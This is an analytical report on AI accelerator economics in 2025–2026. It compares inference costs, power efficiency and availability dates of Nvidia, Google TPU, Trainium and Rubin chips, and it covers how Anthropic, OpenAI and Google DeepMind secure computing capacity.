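In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published a first outside test of Ironwood's inference costs, using its InferenceX benchmark. The test ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight language model, at 8 bits on every chip. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on Nvidia's B300. Ironwood was 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300.

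SemiAnalysis measured how many tokens each system produced but took the hourly costs from its own model, so any error in that model would also affect the tokens-per-dollar results. Ironwood was slower than the Nvidia chips across most of the test, but its lower modeled cost more than made up for that. At 20 tokens per second per user, where throughput on all three chips was within about 5%, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Using Google's internal cost of $1.03 an hour instead of an outside buyer's cost raises that advantage to 77%.

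The test used B200s and B300s in ordinary servers, so it does not directly compare Ironwood with the GB200. Nvidia's rack systems did better. A GB300 rack that ran prefill and decode on separate chips gave about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even when Ironwood was priced at Google's internal cost. Nvidia also stays ahead for customers who accept 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood has no circuits for. SemiAnalysis expects Ironwood to catch up with Nvidia's racks once Google releases more of its serving software.

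Inference costs are a poor guide to training costs. On the DeepSeek R1 model, InferenceX found that a GB200 rack produced 7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s at 54 tokens per second per user, and 20 times as many at 100. The rack's rated 8-bit speed per dollar of owner cost is only 1.6 times the H100's.

Competition from TPUs has also lowered what some customers pay for Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before it installed any TPUs. In their view, Nvidia prefers to invest in its largest customers rather than cut prices, so a published sale price can overstate what those customers really pay.

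### Computing power per megawatt

Electricity has little effect on total cost of ownership (TCO). *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that electricity and data center rent together usually account for less than 20% of TCO, so a chip that needs 20% more of both would raise the total by less than 4%. The GPT-3 test fits this estimate. Its 300 billion tokens would take about 205,000 kilowatt-hours at 2.46 joules per token. That electricity would cost about $16,000 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 10% of the $162,000 total.

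A data center has a fixed power supply, and getting a larger grid connection can take years. For a developer limited by power, the useful measure is H100e per megawatt. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, which includes servers and network equipment but not cooling. The H100 and GB200 rows are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for power per chip.

| Hardware | Watts per chip | H100e per megawatt |
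|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 | 688 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 754 |
| OpenAI's Nvidia mix, end of 2025 | mixed | 945 |
| Google's TPUs | mixed | 1,009 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 1,209 |

Google's 7% lead over OpenAI's mix is too small to mean much, and Epoch AI treats the two as nearly equal in its model. The averages depend on the age of the chips. OpenAI's mix contained about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, and its average would move toward the GB200's figure as the Hoppers left the mix. Trainium2 is slightly more energy-efficient than the H100 but much less efficient than the GB200. Amazon has not published Trainium2's power needs, so that row is the least certain.

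These comparisons work only if the power figures cover the same equipment. The GB200 chip alone draws up to 1,200 watts and the H100 up to 700, which would make the GB200 about 1.5 times as efficient. With the rest of the server included, its advantage grows to about 1.8 times, because 72 powerful chips share the supporting equipment more efficiently. Data centers also need power for cooling and lose some in electrical equipment. Epoch AI allows for a total between 1.1 and 1.7 times what the computing equipment uses, so a gigawatt from the grid could supply 590 to 910 megawatts of computing equipment.

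Whether to rank chips by price or by power use depends on whether the buyer will run out of money or electricity first. At the prices Epoch AI's study implies, $1 billion spent on chips alone would get Amazon either 250,000 Trainium2s, with the computing power of 164,000 H100s, or 27,000 GB200s, with the computing power of 68,000 H100s. Trainium2 is clearly the better choice if Amazon has the 218 megawatts needed to run that many.

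If the developer has only 56 megawatts, it can power the GB200s but only 64,000 Trainium2s, which provide 42,000 H100e. Nvidia's chips then provide 60% more computing power but cost $1 billion, compared with about $260 million for the Trainium2s. Each additional H100e costs about $29,000, nearly five times the cost per H100e on Trainium2. That is worth paying only if the developer needs the computing power before it can get more electricity and has no better use for the money.

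Google was in roughly this position in late 2025. Patel and colleagues identified power as its main bottleneck and said that signing a contract with a new data center supplier could take up to three years. At a site that was already full, a more efficient chip would have helped Google much more than a cheaper one.

A developer who is short of electricity should also multiply H100e per megawatt by the MFU it expects. By these figures, Trainium2 would match a GB200 per megawatt if its MFU were 1.6 times as high. Smaller number formats can also save energy. In the GPT-3 test, moving from 16 bits to 8 cut the estimated energy per token by 32% on the same H100s.

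When the power supply is fixed, it can make sense to replace chips that still work. One megawatt runs about 688 H100s or 478 GB200s, and the GB200s provide 76% more rated speed in total. An owner with spare power would keep the H100s and add the GB200s.

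## On what date does a new chip count as available?

A developer can train a frontier model on a new chip only once thousands of the chips work together reliably, which may take a year and a half from the chip's announcement. Nvidia announced the GB200 in March 2024. The AI company xAI had 110,000 of them online at one site by October 2025, 19 months later. Counting the GB200 as available in 2024 credits Nvidia's customers with computing power that most of them could not use until well into 2025.

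### From announcement to finished model

The maker announces a new chip, usually with speed ratings, and builds *engineering samples*, early units that partners use to test the design and prepare software. It then ships the first chips to customers and counts them as sales. A cloud company declares *general availability* when any customer can order the chip on standard terms, although the company may have no spare chips. *Volume deployment* begins when customers install the chip in large numbers. A developer can start a large training run only after that, and must then refine and test the model before releasing it.

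Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, and mass deployment started around the first half of 2023. Patel and Nishball are not quite consistent about the month, describing December 2024 as two years after the start and April 2025 as 23 months after it. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained on H100s, in July 2024, 28 months after Nvidia's announcement.

The table gives the main dates for five chips. Colossus 1 and 2 are xAI's data centers near Memphis, Tennessee.

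| Chip | Announced | Reached customers | Example of large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | First half of 2023 | 100,000 at Colossus 1, September 2024 |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 2024 | About 700,000 in Indiana, end of 2025 |
| GB200 | March 2024 | Around the end of 2024 | 110,000 at Colossus 2, October 2025 |
| Ironwood | April 2025 | November 2025 | No firm date |
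| Vera Rubin | June 2024 | August 2026 | 72,000 chips shipped a month, December 2026 |

An announcement date can be a poor guide to when a chip becomes available. Nvidia first named Rubin in June 2024, presented the finished rack in January 2026 and began shipping it that August. Customers therefore waited 26 months or 7 months, depending on which event counts as the announcement.

In November 2025, seven months after Google unveiled Ironwood, Marini wrote on the company's blog that the chip was "here for Cloud customers". Some accounts give April 2026 as the date of general availability. Both dates can be right, because Marini did not claim that every customer could order the chip. November 2025 is the better date for a large customer with a contract, and April 2026 is safer for a small one. Neither date applies to Google's own researchers, who don't have to wait for a public launch.

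### The GB200's slow start

Nvidia started selling GB200s around the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. In early 2025, many cloud companies reportedly had the servers but could not use them for months because the racks had heating problems.

The racks had other problems besides heat. Patel and Nishball reported that, in August 2025, unreliable copper connections and immature software still kept even the most advanced operators from doing very large training runs on them. Operators also complained that the tools for finding faults in the connections were poor. Developers completed their frontier training on H100s, H200s and TPUs instead. Programmers also had to rewrite a lot of code. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that low-level routines for the H100 do not run on the GB200 at all.

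Patel and Nishball judged the GB200's rollout only slightly slower than those of earlier generations and expected much better software by the end of 2025. Colossus 2 gives their optimism some support. Epoch AI estimates that its first 110,000 GB200s were online by October 2025 and another 110,000 Blackwell chips by April 2026. However, a chip that is online is not necessarily training a frontier model, and one company's success does not show when others got their racks to work.

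The right date for the GB200 depends on what an analyst wants to know. It is the end of 2024 for Nvidia's sales, and the autumn of 2025 at the earliest for the computing power that developers could use in a very large training run.

### Vera Rubin in December 2026

Rubin was still at the sample stage in July 2026. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a Vera Rubin rack running OpenAI workloads in an Nvidia laboratory. CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack built by Dell. That rack had no scale-out network, so CoreWeave could test how well 72 chips worked together but not how thousands would perform in a training run.

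Reports that month suggested that manufacturing problems could delay the new systems. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the reports at an event in Tokyo (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Later sales support him. As shipments began in August, Nvidia forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*), and it reached that figure (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Data center revenue for the quarter, which ended on October 25, was $107.6 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*), so Rubin made up about 19% of it.

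On December 1, Nvidia executive Ian Buck said in Washington that the company had gone from its first production rack to customer deliveries in only a month, 박 reports. Ibarra and colleagues had expected Rubin to have a faster start than the GB200. Nvidia removed the cables from Rubin's compute trays and had already spent a long time fixing the copper connections in the GB200 rack. Rubin can also run routines written for Blackwell, but programmers will have to rewrite many of them to reach full speed.

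Rubin has since trained models in public tests, posting the fastest times on six of the seven MLPerf benchmarks (Rojas, 2026, *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*). But such short runs do not show that the racks can train together for months. A three-month run started on Rubin in November 2026 would finish in February 2027, so the first large model trained mainly on Rubin will probably come out in 2027.

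### Which chips should be compared with each other?

Analysts can pair rival chips by the year they were announced, by the date customers can first use them, or by age. Pairing by age gives each chip's software the same amount of time to improve.

Announcement years are easy to look up, but matching chips by them produces some absurd comparisons. Nvidia first named Rubin in 2024, the year Google announced Trillium, and Rubin has 19 times Trillium's 8-bit floating-point rating. This mismatch arises largely because Nvidia names its chips long before their release, since its customers have to plan data centers around them. Google could keep its plans private as long as it was the main user of its own chips.

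The date a chip enters service is much more useful to a buyer, or to anyone who wants to know which developer is ahead at a given time. "In service" needs a definition, because Google's staff, a large cloud customer and a small company may get the same chip many months apart.

Comparing chips at the same age helps to judge the designs themselves. An engineer could compare Ironwood's results from November 2026, a year after its launch, with the GB200's from the end of 2025. This removes the older chip's software advantage, which can be large. But it requires good records of past tests, and the result may describe a choice that no buyer ever had.

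### Google's TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's chip with Nvidia's A100 after Nvidia had announced the much faster H100. On MLPerf tests with similar numbers of chips, the TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast as the A100 on the language model BERT and 1.67 times as fast on the image model ResNet. The A100 used 93% more power on BERT and 33% more on ResNet.

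The A100 was slower than the TPU v4 even though its 16-bit rating was 13% higher (312 trillion operations per second against 275 trillion). This is partly because Nvidia rated the A100 at a top clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, but power limits held it to an average of 1,280 megahertz on BERT. At that speed, its rating would be only about 3% higher than the TPU's.

Jouppi and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving out the H100:

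- Both the TPU v4 and the A100 went into production use in 2020, and both use 7-nanometer manufacturing technology.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not offer the H100 in their clouds when the team did its research in 2022, or even when it submitted the final paper in 2023.
- Google's custom is to publish peer-reviewed papers about chips it has already used for some time. Jouppi and colleagues wrote that if Google sold its chips, it might have to publish unreviewed papers much earlier.

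The result depended on which chip the TPU v4 was compared with. The H100's 16-bit rating is 3.2 times the A100's. If the H100 had achieved only half of that gain on these tests, it would have come close to the TPU v4 on ResNet and clearly beaten it on BERT.

The Google team's case is strong as a judgment of engineering. The TPU and the A100 came from the same period and manufacturing generation, and the A100 had roughly 40% more silicon. The team also gave Nvidia a small advantage. For systems of up to 2,048 chips, it used TPU results from an earlier MLPerf round than the A100 results, so Nvidia had more time to improve its software.

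The case for comparing the TPU v4 with the A100 is weaker for a buyer. The 2020 date refers to use inside Google, which did not announce the TPU v4 publicly until 2021. By the time the team presented the paper in June 2023, companies were installing H100s in large numbers, and someone choosing hardware that summer needed to know how the H100 compared. Matching chips by announcement year would not have settled which one to compare either, because 2021 is midway between the A100's announcement year and the H100's.

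Jouppi and colleagues proposed comparing the H100 with a successor to the TPU v4 widely deployed at about the same time, for example in 2023, and made with similar technology. The closest candidate is probably the TPU v5p, which Google announced in December 2023. Its 16-bit rating is less than half the H100's. Ratings don't reliably predict real speed, as the A100's results showed, but to outperform the H100, the TPU v5p would have had to reach more than twice as large a share of its rated speed. The TPU v4's better performance than the A100 is therefore good evidence about chips from 2020 but poor evidence that Google was ahead in 2023.

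### Rubin and two versions of its predecessor

Ibarra and colleagues ran into a similar problem in July 2026 when they analyzed CoreWeave's results for the pre-production Rubin rack. CoreWeave had tested inference with the DeepSeek R1 model and reported about ten times the GB200's output per megawatt. But its GB200 figures came from 2025, when the chip's software was still immature. Ibarra and colleagues also compared Rubin with the GB300, using results from July 2026.

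The table shows Rubin's output per megawatt as a multiple of each older system's. The speed in the first column is the rate at which each user receives tokens.

| Tokens per second per user | GB200, 2025 software | GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | Under 3 | About 2 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4 |

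At 150 tokens per second, the choice of baseline changes Rubin's lead by a factor of at least 2.5. Some of that difference comes from the GB300's better hardware, but much of it probably comes from software, which also sped up the H100 considerably in 2024. The 5.4 figure is also unclear, because the article's introduction gives it as Rubin's lead over the GB200, while the detailed results give it as the lead over the GB300, at a speed the older chip can barely reach.

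Ibarra and colleagues also compared Rubin with the GB200 on current software by cost. An hour on a Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57, against $1.84 for a GB200. But each token cost about 1.5 times as much on the GB200 as on Rubin at up to 100 tokens per second, and 3 times as much at 200.

CoreWeave's choice of baseline has some merit, because Rubin's software was even younger in July 2026 than the GB200's had been in 2025, and it will surely improve. But two chips of the same age don't always have equally mature software. Rubin's programmers could start with Blackwell's routines, while Blackwell's programmers had to start from scratch. Comparing the chips at the same age therefore credits Rubin's design with work that programmers did on the GB200.

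A company buying in July 2026 would have run the GB200 with that month's software, so the same-date comparison is the right one for its decision. That comparison probably understates the lead Rubin will have in a year, because the newer chip has more room to improve.

### Chips sold and chips running

Totals of chips sold include many that are still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. When sales grow quickly, this makes a large difference, because so many of the chips are new. Suppose that the total number sold triples every year and that each chip starts work *L* years after its sale. The chips running today are then the ones that makers had sold *L* years ago:

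Share running = 3^(−*L*)

With the total tripling each year, 76% of it is in service if chips take one quarter to enter service, and 58% if they take two. If the total only doubled each year, the shares would be 84% and 71%.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies this idea to actual sales. Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million (80%) were running by then. If they take two quarters, about 12 million (60%) were. These shares are slightly higher than the formula gives, partly because growth was uneven. A rise from 16 million to 20 million in one quarter corresponds to growth of 2.4 times a year, although the figures are too rounded to support a precise rate.

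Because of the lag, dividing one company's running chips by all the chips sold worldwide also understates the company's share of running capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025. That is 9% of all the computing power sold, but 11% of what was running if the lag was one quarter and 14% if it was two.

Some of the delay occurs before a chip reaches a data center. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, which still has to assemble the servers and ship them to the data center. The data center then installs and tests them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

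A system's design can shorten the wait. Google could not use a TPU v3 system until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips, so one late component delayed the whole machine. With the TPU v4, it could use each block of 64 chips as soon as that block was ready. Nvidia plans to put seven Vera Rubin racks into a container at the factory. It expects this to cut construction time from about six months to as little as 14 days, but only where the site is already prepared.

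Good data on these delays is scarce, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. Any single average can give a badly wrong answer, because the lag varies so much between chips. Epoch AI imagines a case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work at once. If the total triples each year, the share running is:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 56%

The average lag in this case is eight months, for which the simple formula gives 48%. Using the typical chip's lag of one year gives 33%. The simple formula gives too low a
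 figure because the chips that start quickly include the newest ones, and a fast-growing market has many new chips.

Lags also differ between chip generations. In the first half of 2025, problems with the GB200 meant that an unusually small share of sold chips was running. Customers will eventually stop buying chips if they cannot install the ones they have, so continued growth in Nvidia's sales is some evidence, after the fact, that they were getting their earlier purchases to work.

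A chip that has just gone on sale needs its own calculation. If Rubin shipments rose steadily from zero over the four months to early December 2026, the total shipped would grow with the square of the time since August. With a six-week lag, about 39% of the Rubins shipped by early December would be running. With a three-month lag, only 6% would be. Applying the market-wide figure of 76% to Rubin would therefore greatly overstate its contribution to training in 2026.

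### Start now or wait for a faster chip?

Because chips keep improving, a developer with a deadline may get more done by starting later. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when this is true. Suppose that the speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, from *H* today. A developer buys its chips at time *S* and trains until a fixed deadline *T*. Each dollar then provides this much computation:

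Computation per dollar = *H* × e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

If speed grows at a proportional rate *g*, waiting slightly longer to start makes training faster but leaves less time for it. The gain and the loss are equal when the remaining time is 1/*g*, so that is the best run length. A developer with more time than that should wait, and one with less should have started already.

Sevilla and colleagues put *g* at 0.281, which means that performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. The best run would then last almost 3.6 years, far longer than any developer trains. This simple version assumes that the developer has a fixed budget and deadline, buys its chips, and keeps them for the whole run. It also assumes that hardware progress is smooth and that training software does not improve. The answer changes a lot when some of these assumptions go:

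| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to delay a training run only if the developer cannot add chips later. A developer that can add them may as well start and spend the new money as it comes in. Better algorithms are harder to adopt halfway through a run, so they remain a reason to wait.

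Epoch AI has since updated the estimate, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. These equal continuous rates of 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40 and give a best training run length of 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). Algorithms account for nearly four-fifths of the combined rate. If only hardware improved, the best length would be more than three years, so new chips are a much weaker reason to delay a run than the 8.6 months might suggest.

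In practice, new chips arrive in jumps every year or two. For an equal number of chips, waiting for a faster one pays if:

Wait < time to deadline × (1 − 1 ÷ speed advantage)

The availability date a developer uses can reverse its decision about whether to wait for a new chip. Suppose that in March 2024 a developer could start at once on H100s or wait for the same number of GB200s, which have 2.53 times the rated 8-bit speed. If it expected to start on the GB200s at the end of 2024, waiting made sense for any deadline more than 15 months away. But if its GB200s did not become usable until October 2025, waiting made sense only for deadlines more than 31 months away, in late 2026 or beyond.

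Price also affects how long a buyer should wait for a new chip. Rubin was twice as fast as GB300 on MLPerf's DeepSeek-V3 test, but Ibarra and colleagues estimate that it costs its owner 1.5 times as much per hour, so it does about 1.3 times as much training per dollar. At that ratio, a buyer with a fixed budget and a year until its deadline should wait no more than three months for Rubin. On the other six tests, Rubin's speed advantage roughly matched its extra cost, so the same buyer would gain almost nothing by waiting. A buyer short of electricity or space might still prefer Rubin.

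A developer that rents chips and needs only a small part of a cloud company's capacity can wait until close to the deadline, then train briefly on many more chips. Developers of the largest models can't count on this, because few cloud companies have that many spare chips.

The most questionable assumption is a fixed deadline, since developers can postpone a release. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, so the largest model in any quarter tends to come from a laboratory whose run was close to the best length. This reasonably supports an upper limit, but it does not predict how long a particular run will last.

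Developers may soon reach that limit. Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest sensible length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep training computation growing at the same rate.

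## Who can buy, rent or use each chip?

A chip can be on the market and still be out of reach for most developers. In late 2026, anyone can rent a few Nvidia GPUs by the hour, but few companies can get 100,000 of them at one site, and Google sells TPUs outright only to selected customers. Developers get chips in four ways:

- They belong to the company that designed the chip, as Google DeepMind does.
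- They rent from a cloud company, by the hour or for several years.
- They buy chips or finished racks and install them in a building they own or lease.
- They reserve part of a maker's future production, often years ahead and usually measured in gigawatts.

Only very large customers make reservations. The table shows the other forms of access as of December 2026.

| Chips | Designer's own use | Cloud rental | Direct purchase |
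|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Research and software | Most AI clouds | Any buyer that export law allows |
| AMD Instinct | Research and software | Several clouds, including Oracle's | Any buyer that export law allows |
| Google TPUs | Gemini and other Google products | Google Cloud | Selected customers since mid-2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's models and products | Amazon's cloud | Planned from late 2027 |
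| Huawei Ascend | Huawei's models and products | Chinese clouds | Mostly Chinese buyers |

### Direct sales of TPUs

Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent, Alphabet, did not name the customers, but said Alphabet had recorded only a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected more in 2027. Renting from Google Cloud is therefore still the normal way to use a TPU.

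Under a much larger April 2026 agreement, Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity between 2027 and 2031, according to the investment site inter.capital. Google's TPUs averaged about 1,009 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that efficiency, 3.5 gigawatts of computing equipment would provide about 3.5 million H100e, and newer chips should provide considerably more.

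Anthropic does not necessarily own the chips sold directly to it. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis still counted more than 400,000 TPUs as direct purchases by Anthropic, which would cost about $10 billion by SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate. But Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

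Epoch AI has traced roughly $35 billion of debt for buying TPU systems that Anthropic leases. Broadcom has agreed, under certain conditions, to support much of this financing if Anthropic stops paying. Google designed the chips and Broadcom supplies them. Lenders provide most of the money, and Fluidstack provides data centers to run the chips in.

### Who gets scarce chips first

Google meets its own need for TPUs before selling them to others. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that the company's "first priority" was to allocate what it needed to compete in frontier AI, Ghoshal reports. Sales to others depend on demand and on how many chips Google can spare.

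Nvidia doesn't publish who gets its new chips first, but by mid-2026 OpenAI and CoreWeave had access to early Vera Rubin racks. Large customers are useful early testers because they have engineers who can find faults and buildings ready for the finished product. Early access also lets them learn to program the chip months before a small company can rent one.

Long contracts add to this advantage. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Its total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, are $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September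 2026, about three times what Anthropic was spending on computing in the second quarter.

A cloud company can borrow against promises like these to build data centers. It then has little reason to keep many chips free for short rentals, so smaller customers compete for what is left. Anthropic's 2025 deal was for a million Ironwood chips, more than the roughly 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Hourly GPU prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely causes.

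These contracts may eventually help smaller buyers. Some of the new data centers would not exist without a large tenant, and older chips may become cheaper to rent when that tenant moves to newer ones. But a data center that opens in 2029 won't help a startup that needs chips this year.

Buyers can also pay in advance, which gives the chip maker money to order memory and packaging and can secure earlier delivery. Few small companies can afford this. Anthropic has instead been able to borrow from a supplier. Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent through notes that carry 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic does not have to pay it in cash as it builds up. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe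 about $65 billion with annual compounding.

### Owning chips and using them

Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company, but Google DeepMind may use less than half of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so its totals do not show how much each developer can use. Epoch AI therefore made a separate estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

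Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, roughly three-quarters of it in TPUs and the rest in Nvidia GPUs. Some of these chips were still awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the total, or 3.42 million H100e, was running. Alphabet's finance chief said about half of Google's machine learning capacity served Google Cloud.

DeepMind's models use part of both halves. Google Cloud rents chips to outside companies such as Anthropic, but it also runs Gemini for business customers. The other half supports DeepMind's research and Google's consumer chatbot, along with older systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

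DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 46%

Applying this to the chips that were running gives about 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100e. Google owned nearly three times that amount, but DeepMind may have had no more computing power available than OpenAI did.

The even split between Cloud and internal use comes from a company statement, but DeepMind's share of each half is largely guesswork. Epoch AI's range is 20% to 60% of the Cloud half and 40% to 80% of the internal half. DeepMind would have about 1.0 million H100e if both shares were at their lowest, and about 2.4 million if both were at their highest.

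Other evidence suggests that the central estimate may be a little low. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's capacity. That would be 1.37 million of the running H100e, so the central estimate would leave only about 200,000 for serving Gemini. On the other hand, recommendation systems may take up around half of Meta's chips, and Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, so it may also need many chips.

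A developer may not be able to train on all the chips that run its models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research. Epoch AI notes that counting such capacity can change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on development. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

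### How Anthropic and OpenAI get their chips

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by electric power, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. TPUs and Nvidia GPUs made up the rest. Amazon offers Trainium2 to any cloud customer, but on the central estimate, Anthropic was using about 58% of the chips Amazon had deployed.

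Anthropic then added suppliers quickly. In April 2026 it expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and signed one with CoreWeave. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Both belong to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had taken over xAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

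Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon and Google, but it chose Nvidia GPUs for its largest new agreement, the Colossus deal. The market research firm IDC (2026) argues that this weakens the case that custom chips are close to displacing Nvidia's in the largest expansions. But the deal is weak evidence that Anthropic prefers Nvidia, because SpaceX had a huge data center already running and Anthropic needed capacity at once. IDC argues more convincingly that smaller GPU clouds could not offer such a large block of chips, power and networking in one place.

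Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. According to Forlini, the software covers Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, and Pichai described doing so as Google's policy.

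Anthropic will reduce its reliance on rival cloud companies through a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic will still depend on chip designers and landlords.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips, which it rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia said in its annual report that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

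In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD announced a plan for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as OpenAI met targets. Later that month, OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of a chip that OpenAI would design, with the first racks also due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. A cloud deal with Amazon in February 2026 also gave OpenAI access to Trainium. These announcements describe future capacity, so they are weak evidence of which chips OpenAI could train on in 2026.

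### The price of scarcity

Google also rents chips from SpaceX, although it has millions of its own. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The Next Web reports that Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet rising demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. A month has about 730 hours, so the hourly price is:

$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = $11.46 per GPU

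Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's original deal at roughly 325,000 GPUs, which comes to $5.27 an hour for each GPU. The table compares both with the rates SemiAnalysis found in August 2025 for three-year contracts.

| Rental | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| H100, August 2025 | 1.30 |
| H200, August 2025 | 1.60 |
| GB200, August 2025 | 3.30 |
| GB300, August 2025 | 3.96 |
| Anthropic from SpaceX, 2026 | 5.27 |
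| Google from SpaceX, 2026 | 11.46 |

The number of GPUs in Anthropic's deal is uncertain. Constellation Research puts it at more than 222,000, perhaps because it leaves out Colossus 2. That count would raise the price to as much as $7.71. Anthropic's average price is probably lower than Google's partly because Colossus 1 contains many older chips, including the H100s that xAI installed in 2024. Constellation Research assumes that Google is renting more advanced GPUs.

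Google's price is 2.9 times the 2025 rate for a GB300. The price also covers ordinary processors, memory and related equipment, but GPU rents normally include most of these too, so these extras explain little of the difference.

The length of the commitment matters much more. Google would pay $30.4 billion over the full 33-month contract, but Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) argues that its terms require less. After December 31, 2026, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Google gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay for about six months, or $5.5 billion.

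An on-demand price is therefore a fairer comparison than a three-year contract price. In August 2025, an H100 cost between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much on demand as on a three-year contract. If the same ratio held for the GB300, and its price rose by the 30% that Epoch AI reports for 2026, it would rent for between $7.90 and $11.90 an hour. Google's price is near the top of that range, even though a customer renting 110,000 GPUs would normally expect a discount. Google was probably paying extra to get so many chips quickly.

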